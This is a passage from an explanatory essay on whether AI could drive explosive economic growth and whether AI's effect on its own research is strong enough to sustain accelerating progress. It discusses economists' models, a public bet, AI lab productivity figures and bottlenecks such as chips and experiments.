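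| | Past patterns continue | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per person at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If the last human tasks disappear only gradually | Approaches about 19% a year in the distant future | Infinite income by about 2060 |

In the slower scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent. The strength of the loop is approximately

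(people's yearly improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

With people improving by 0.5 per cent a year, machines taking over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks and output growing by 3 per cent, this comes to about 1 (the exact figure in the model is 0.95). As with φ, the threshold is 1. Below it, growth eventually settles at a constant rate that depends on population growth, while above it, growth sustains its own acceleration and rises without limit. The figure for the computer industry is about 2.

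A value of 0.95 is uncomfortably close to the threshold of 1. At 0.90 the long-run growth rate would be 9 per cent instead of 19, and slightly above 1 it would have no upper limit. Such small differences are well within the uncertainty about how many tasks firms have automated, but they would have little effect for decades because the loop starts so slowly.

The distant future also depends on whether there are tasks that machines can never do. If machines became infinitely good at 95 per cent of tasks but could never do the rest, output would rise about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3. Growth would then fall to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. If machines could eventually do everything, growth would explode. In the slower scenario, these two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from growth figures in the coming decades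 which one we were on.

In the fast scenario, growth of 4.2 per cent begins in 2020, but actual American growth has stayed near 2 per cent. Even if all machines began today to improve the way computers do, the scenario's dates would have to be several years later.

### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

The heads of some AI companies expect much faster growth than this. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 per cent a year. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's abilities to keep exploding. They accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. In their view, it could happen soon only if five things were all true:

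1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap, and not on messy jobs, scarce materials or services in which human contact is part of what they are buying.
3. There are customers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

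The first condition is a version of David's delay, and the second is the weak-link problem. Weak links also matter for the fourth condition, because damage to one can do a lot of harm. Jones gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system.

The five conditions are not fully independent. An AI system able to automate most of the economy quickly could probably automate much research too, so it would be a mistake to multiply the odds of each condition. The fifth may not be necessary, because in the arithmetic of machine workers an economy can grow by more than 30 per cent a year without any new technology if those workers are cheap enough. That result depends on the first three conditions.

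Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5 per cent a year a much more reasonable baseline, and stress that even this would be huge. They recommend thinking first about how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate:

| Income after 15 years | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.7% |
| Ten times today's | 16.6% |

Growth of 16.6 per cent a year for 30 years would make people a hundred times richer. This calculation is a useful check on careless predictions, but it doesn't rule out tenfold growth. The weak-link formula limits the size of the gain from a technology, but not how fast the gain arrives. Suppose AI made 90 per cent of the economy free, multiplying output by ten. Growth would be 4.7 per cent a year if this took 50 years, and 26 per cent a year if it took ten.

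Anthropic's economists reach double-digit growth only in the most extreme of their three scenarios, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. In that scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work without supervision, businesses adopt it very quickly, and growth reaches 15 per cent a year. American output in 2030 is then 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work, but firms do not use it everywhere they could, and output is only 8 per cent higher. The 32 per cent gain is between the 18 and 50 per cent that the weak-link formula gives for making computer work free, so its size is plausible if AI really can take over knowledge work. The claim that this could happen by 2030 is more doubtful.

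### A bet on growth by 2033

In August 2026 Moll bet 40,000 dollars against 10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, co-author of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill wins if inflation-adjusted American income per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 per cent above its previous peak. The peak must be at least a year old, and rebounds from recessions do not count. The population figure counts only humans, even if official statistics start to include AI systems. Three other people joined on the same terms, bringing the total to 240,000 dollars against 60,000.

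At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 per cent, so both sides could think it will probably not happen. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) supports Moll's side but treats the disagreement as genuine.

The bet is a demanding test of fast growth. MacAskill would lose even in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, in which growth is still below 10 per cent in 2033. He could also lose in Anthropic's extreme scenario, because its 15 per cent is growth in total output, and growth per person would be slightly lower with a rising population. A win for Moll would therefore rule out very little about growth in the 2040s.

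### Could the last human tasks go quickly?

In the weak-link formula, the gain grows without limit as s approaches 100 per cent, so someone who expects AI to do nearly everything can accept the formula and still predict an explosion. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists and AI researchers disagree largely because economists regard weak links as a serious limit.

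The blog Bayesian Investor makes this argument against Jones and Tonetti. It says AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned on one task to others. It expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade, and growth to reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. It also notes that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show a recent change. The fastest scenario it quotes, with growth of 13 per cent in 2040, is faster than any in the March 2026 paper and probably comes from a different version.

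We can use Jones and Tonetti's figures to calculate how sharp a break this would be. They estimate that people still did 19 per cent of tasks in 2023. The time needed to reduce this to 5 per cent depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks:

| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Time until people do 5% of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | About 79 years |
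| 4.2% (computer industry, 1987–2017) | About 32 years |
| 13% | About 10 years |

To get there in a decade, automation would have to advance about eight times as fast as it has since 1950. The remaining tasks may also be the hardest. Jones and Tonetti mention helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outdo people at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth. The evidence is mostly from software, and the post claims without argument that it carries over to physical work.

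However, we cannot determine from a calibration based on the past whether a general AI system would break the pattern. If one improvement in AI let it take over hundreds of tasks at once, the tasks still done by people would not disappear at the slow, steady rate of the past 70 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu object that many arguments about bottlenecks contain no numbers. They say a critic has to show that a shortage would keep growth below 30 per cent a year, not only that some input is scarce. They found, for example, that investment delays lower the predicted growth rate only slightly, even if new AI workers take a few years to come into service. They still take some shortages seriously, including those of land, energy and any capital that takes a long time to build.

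Jones and Tonetti have since supplied numbers for one kind of bottleneck, so the objection is now weaker. But their slow scenario describes AI that gradually takes over more tasks, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu ask what would happen if AI could flexibly replace people at most or all of them. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do every task. The two pairs mainly disagree about how soon machines will take over the last human tasks.

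Erdil and Besiroglu are less convincing on the objection that some people prefer goods and services made by humans. They suspect that critics who raise it are not taking seriously the idea of an AI that can do what people do. But a parent who wants a human teacher may not care how capable the AI is.

Even partial automation might speed up growth considerably if it happened fast enough. In the simulations in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks, though explosive growth requires 50 to 70 per cent. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, making tasks that account for 30 per cent of the economy free would raise output by 43 per cent. Spread over two years, that would be growth of about 20 per cent a year, but growth would soon slow unless automation continued or another source of growth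 replaced it.

Besiroglu notes in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 per cent a year while catching up with richer ones. Construction and training therefore need not hold growth to 2 per cent, although these countries had the advantage of being able to import the machines they lacked.

### Which tasks stay human

To settle the argument, economists would need to know which tasks still require people and what share of total spending goes on them. Counting tasks is not enough. If AI did 99 per cent of tasks but people spent half their income on the remaining 1 per cent, making everything else free would only double output. This assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half and excludes any gain from moving workers to the remaining tasks.

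For example, suppose that people now spend 20 per cent of their income on tasks that AI will never do, and that AI makes everything else free. Output would then rise fivefold. Growth would average 17 per cent a year if this took ten years, and 5.5 per cent if it took thirty. Moll and Imas could be right about the next 15 years if the change took thirty years and wrong if it took ten, even though the human share of spending is the same in both cases.

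The share of spending that goes to human tasks will also change along the way. When machines make some tasks cheaper, weak links shift spending towards the tasks that people still do, just as computing has become a smaller part of business income since 2000. If the human share rose while AI became much cheaper and more capable, that would suggest weak links were holding growth back. A steady fall would mean that machines were taking over human tasks faster than those tasks could gain in importance.

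Researchers could begin by repeating Jones and Tonetti's estimate of automated tasks with data from 2024 onwards and having experts in each industry check ChatGPT's answers. If machines were still taking over less than 2 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, the slow scenario would look about right. A rate near 10 per cent, sustained for several years in both physical and office work, would be strong evidence that AI was different from earlier technologies, even if total growth had not yet risen much.

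## Is AI's effect on its own research strong enough to sustain acceleration?

AI systems may take over most of the tasks in AI research before they can do much of the work elsewhere in the economy. AI could then improve faster and faster for a while even if economic growth stayed near 2 per cent a year. Whether that acceleration would sustain itself depends on how much research effort each improvement adds and how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

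### Steady progress and growing research teams

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how quickly progress gets harder in many older fields. They divided each field's yearly percentage improvement by its number of researchers, and called the result research productivity. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the earnings of a typical graduate.

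In the United States, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold. At this rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing steadily. Research productivity also fell for most crops, for new medicines and in more than 85 per cent of the companies in the sample, although in some cancer research it rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling.

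Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in Bloom and colleagues' title. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as many transistors (the tiny switches on a chip) as the first did. It hardly seems surprising that this takes 25 times as many researchers. The criticism of the wording is fair, and Bloom and colleagues concede that their title should perhaps have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But a feedback loop accelerates only if the percentage growth rate rises, so percentages are the right measure here.

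### What chips would have needed to accelerate

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971. According to Bloom and colleagues, the research effort behind this rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

Chip research effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors doubled every two years for 43 years, or 21.5 doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings in the number of transistors. The result depends on which companies and projects count as chip research. On the narrowest count, effort rose 8-fold, which would mean about seven transistor doublings for each doubling of effort. On the broadest, it rose 26-fold, which would mean about four and a half. 80,000 Hours uses another measure of the industry's progress and calculates that doubling investment raises computing power 5.6-fold, or two and a half doublings.

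All of these are high returns. In the Jones model, returns of 5 correspond to a β of 0.2, so that

growth rate of chips = δ × L / A^0.2

where L is the research effort and A is how good the chips already are. When chips become 1,000 times as good, further progress becomes 1,000^0.2, or about four times, as hard. Growth then speeds up only if research effort has risen more than fourfold. For the loop to sustain itself, the better chips would have to supply that extra effort:

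| Extra research effort from a 1% better chip | Research effort once chips are 1,000 times as good | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 times as much | Half as fast |
| 0.2% | 4 times as much | Unchanged |
| 0.3% | 8 times as much | Twice as fast |

The threshold is therefore about 0.2 per cent, or 0.4 per cent on the figures that 80,000 Hours uses. This is harder to reach than it may sound, because measured research productivity already includes the help engineers got from the better design software that better chips made possible. Even with that help, it fell by about 7 per cent a year. To reach the threshold, better chips would have had to add another 0.2 per cent on top of what design software contributed.

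Chips could increase research effort only indirectly, by selling well enough for chipmakers to hire more engineers. If those sales had paid for the entire rise in research effort, this feedback loop would have been just strong enough to keep growth steady. Even then, chipmakers had to compete with other industries for a limited supply of engineers.

AI could remove this limit. If AI systems could do all the work of chip engineers, a 1 per cent better chip could run about 1 per cent more of them. That would add about 1 per cent to research effort, which is five times the threshold. A high return to research is therefore not enough to make a technology accelerate, but it can make machine researchers matter a great deal.

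### Three elasticities multiplied together

Software has a faster loop, because it needs no new factories. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues set out what it would take for that loop to sustain its own acceleration. Their condition concerns algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computing power to train an AI system to a given level of ability. It has three parts:

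return to research × extra research effort from better AI × better AI from better algorithms > 1

Each part is an elasticity. The return to research is defined as in the Jones model but applied to algorithms. The next part measures how much effective research effort rises when AI systems become more capable, and the last measures how much more capable they become when algorithms improve.

This is the condition from the simple growth model in another form. In the earlier example, existing technology had a direct effect of 0.5 on further progress, and AI added 0.3, for a total of 0.8. In the new version, the direct effect becomes a return to research of 1 / (1 − 0.5), or 2. Multiplying that return by AI's 0.3 gives 0.6, which is below 1, like the earlier total. If AI's contribution doubles to 0.6, the product is 1.2 and the loop sustains itself.

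Because the condition holds outside inputs fixed, it asks whether progress would speed up if a company hired nobody and bought no more chips.

### Where the 15 per cent and the 9 per cent come from

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

One estimate of the return to research compares growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of staff at leading AI companies and the computing power available for experiments. Progress has therefore grown about as fast as the effort behind it, which would put the return to research at about 1.

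The estimate of how algorithms affect capabilities comes from how the index rises with the computing power used in training. It assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling computing power. Under that assumption, improving algorithmic efficiency by 1 per cent adds about 0.065 points to the index, and tripling it adds about seven points.

With a return of 1, the missing number must be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would have reached the threshold at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made research there at least 15 per cent more productive.

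The 9 per cent comes from a longer comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If productivity rose fourfold over 16 points, it rose by about 9 per cent a point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. To meet the threshold of 15 per cent, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

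### How wrong these numbers could be

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It comes from engineers' self-reports in a survey that Anthropic published alongside a different AI system, Claude Mythos Preview. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only about 2 to 4 per cent per point.

Making engineers more productive also doesn't raise total research effort by the same proportion, because research needs computing power too. By one estimate in the paper, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading AI systems. If so, making people four times as productive would raise total research effort only about 1.6-fold (the cube root of 4). Spread over 16 points, that is an increase of 3 per cent per point, a fifth of what the threshold requires.

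The 9 per cent figure may also be too low. It is an average, but whether acceleration continues depends on the effect of the next improvement. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 30 per cent in total, the last eight must have roughly tripled it, a gain of about 15 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

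The threshold itself is uncertain too, because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. The table keeps the other assumptions the same and changes only that figure, using estimates that the paper lists:

| Algorithmic efficiency multiplies each year by | Return to research | Gain per index point needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 | 1.1 | 13% |
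| 10 | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 per cent a point would already be enough to sustain acceleration. But if companies have recently increased their research effort more than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

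We can also estimate the missing elasticity without asking engineers how much AI helps them. An older study implies that one more point on the index is worth as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of an AI system. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems gives the effect on all research. If the figure is 30 per cent, companies would have to spend just over half of their research budgets on running AI systems to reach the threshold. If it is 15 per cent, even the entire budget would fall slightly short. No company publishes its share, but OpenAI's figure suggests that it can change quickly.

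The calibration is therefore evidence that the loop was probably below the threshold over the past two years, but it is much weaker evidence about the next two years.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish figures on how much of their work AI does. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it added to its software in May 2026, and that its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own AI systems to make those ratings.

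These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. If AI took over 26 per cent of the work without needing any human time, and people spent the time saved on the rest, output would rise by about 35 per cent. It could rise by more if AI also did useful work that nobody had time for before, or by less if people had to spend much of their time checking the results.

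Evidence on research judgement is more relevant, because somebody has to decide which experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Favaro and Clark in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. AI systems also tend to beat people given 8 to 40 hours on a well-defined optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

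Other studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite have mixed results. In 2025, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that AI-generated ideas for AI research earned high ratings compared with people's ideas. But in 2026, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in choosing ideas and in carrying them out. Four attempts are a very small sample, and newer systems might do better. If AI's judgement remains weak, a company could automate nearly all of its coding and still need people to tell whether the research was any good.

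### A doubled pace from a loop that cannot sustain itself

In September 2026 Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, but that finding may already be out of date. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, writes that Anthropic has since acknowledged its current pace could be twice that of 2024–25. He argues that this would largely meet the company's own definition of recursive self-improvement. It would not meet Favaro and Clark's strict definition, which requires full automation.

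METR has also studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded, as quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that progress sped up in late 2025 for reasons other than faster growth in training computing power. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders cannot check it because it relies on Anthropic's own index of capabilities and on data that are not public.

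Even a doubled pace would not show that the loop can sustain itself. Suppose that a company keeps adding staff and computing power at the same rate as before, and that the three elasticities multiply to a loop strength below 1. AI's help then raises the pace of progress until it settles at

pace = pace without AI's help / (1 − loop strength)

This has the same form as the formula for the compiler, but here people keep supplying more effort from outside:

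| Loop strength | Eventual pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times as fast as without AI's help |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Never settles |

In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the loop strength is 0.6, which is 9 per cent divided by the threshold of 15 per cent. A loop of that strength could eventually make progress two and a half times as fast, but progress would still slow if the company stopped adding people and chips.

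If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. That corresponds to a loop strength of 0.4 if the pace has settled. If the pace is still rising, the loop could be stronger, and even above the threshold, because a loop that strong would also double the pace before raising it further.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model. The speed of progress alone doesn't show whether a loop has crossed the threshold, because a company can move fast by spending more, and a loop just above the threshold accelerates too slowly at first for anyone to notice.

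Burtsev compares how much an improvement in AI adds to research productivity with how much harder further progress becomes, after allowing for gains lost between the laboratory and the next AI system. Suppose an improvement could make research 12 per cent more productive, but only half of that gain survives testing and review, while further progress becomes 8 per cent harder. The ratio is then 6 / 8, or 0.75. If better testing let three-quarters of the gain through, the ratio would be 9 / 8, above the threshold of 1, even though the AI system was no more capable.

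Companies can also learn from one another. If each of two similar companies has a loop strength of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from its rival's, their combined strength is 1.1. Together they would form a loop that sustains itself, even though neither company's would alone. Measurements from inside a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

### Naam's case against an explosion

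Ramez Naam, who used the example of Intel to argue against a runaway singularity in 2010, returned to the question in September 2026 with *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which estimates that AI's feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies, but sees no evidence of a sudden explosion soon. He acknowledges that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

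If Naam's estimate refers to the same kind of loop strength, that strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI would speed up progress by at most about 25 per cent. That agrees with the calculation in which salaries are a third of research costs. It is harder to reconcile with the pace at Anthropic doubling mostly because of AI. METR's later finding weakens one of Naam's arguments, that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating.

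His argument about diminishing returns still stands. Each improvement in AI may speed up research less than the one before, and further progress may need ever more money and computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has become more expensive. A company that spends much more to go somewhat faster is adding effort from outside the feedback loop.

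In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam questions how much running more copies of an AI would help. In the experiments he reviews, large groups of AI agents get through many problems faster, but adding agents soon does little to help them solve harder ones. Models of an intelligence explosion often assume much larger gains. If Naam is right, a hundredfold increase in the number of AI agents doing research could bring the hardest questions barely closer to an answer. He warns that there are few experiments so far and that the results may change.

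The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects such a change. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems within a few years. In both fields, a system that applies existing ideas with great persistence can find many results that people have missed. But a mathematician can often check a proof without running anything, while testing a new way of training AI may require a large and expensive training run.

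METR's report has led many people to expect faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI systems will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Even full automation would not settle whether the acceleration sustains itself, because the loop's strength could still be below 1.

### Limits set by experiments, chips and data

Experiments already take up most of the computing power in AI research. According to an estimate in a paper by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 to train the systems it released, and most of the rest went on experiments. If the number of AI researchers multiplied but the supply of chips for experiments did not, many researchers would have ideas they could not test. How much this would slow them down is unknown. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried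 to estimate how easily extra researchers can replace extra experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

Some algorithms also work well only on a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capabilities = (A or T, whichever is smaller) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capabilities from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until the company has more chips. Real algorithms are probably less restricted, but research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests that much past progress did depend on growing computing power. If so, an automated laboratory might discover excellent methods years before it had enough computing power to use them.

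More chips require money, power and places to put them. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI companies can pay for some of the expansion from their own sales, which creates another feedback loop. 80,000 Hours reports that their computing power has grown three- to fourfold a year and their revenues four- to fivefold, and considers this loop better supported by evidence than the one through algorithms. But investors still provide most of the money leading laboratories spend, so the loop also depends on what investors expect from AI.

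Data may also limit acceleration, because some of the progress that researchers attribute to better algorithms comes from better data. Filtering out poor text before training may help only once. But developers can more easily produce new exercises for later stages of training, and AI systems could help design them.

Limits like these could produce the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only the second:

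| Efficiency of the second stage | Efficiency of training as a whole |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 |

The first improvements speed up training a great deal, but the overall speed can never double unless the first stage improves too. AI will probably help most where checking results takes few resources, such as timing how fast a program runs. Testing designs for new kinds of AI systems takes more. A company might therefore accelerate dramatically for a year, slow down, and then accelerate again once AI became useful for the next part of the work.

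### Measurements that would settle it

AI companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much of their research spending goes to staff, experiments and running AI systems, and how fast each is growing. Good public figures on the computing power used to train AI systems end in 2024. More recent figures, combined with the spending data, would give a much better estimate of the return to research.

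The effect of better AI on research is harder to measure, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial. A company could give some research teams its latest AI system and others a system that scores ten points lower on Epoch's index. If each point raises research productivity by 15 per cent, the teams with the latest system should be about four times as productive as the others. At 9 per cent a point the ratio would be about 2.4, and at 3 per cent about 1.3. The trial would have to measure improvements in the AI systems the teams were developing, because lines of code or hours saved could rise without much effect on progress.

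A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, computing power for experiments is not yet a serious bottleneck. If doubling the researchers would achieve very little, adding AI researchers won't help much until there are more chips.

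Companies would have to repeat these measurements with each new generation of AI. If the gain rose from 9 per cent a point to 12 and then 15, that would be a clear warning, even if progress still looked steady. If the gain per point fell while the pace of progress kept rising, the extra speed would come mainly from new staff and chips.
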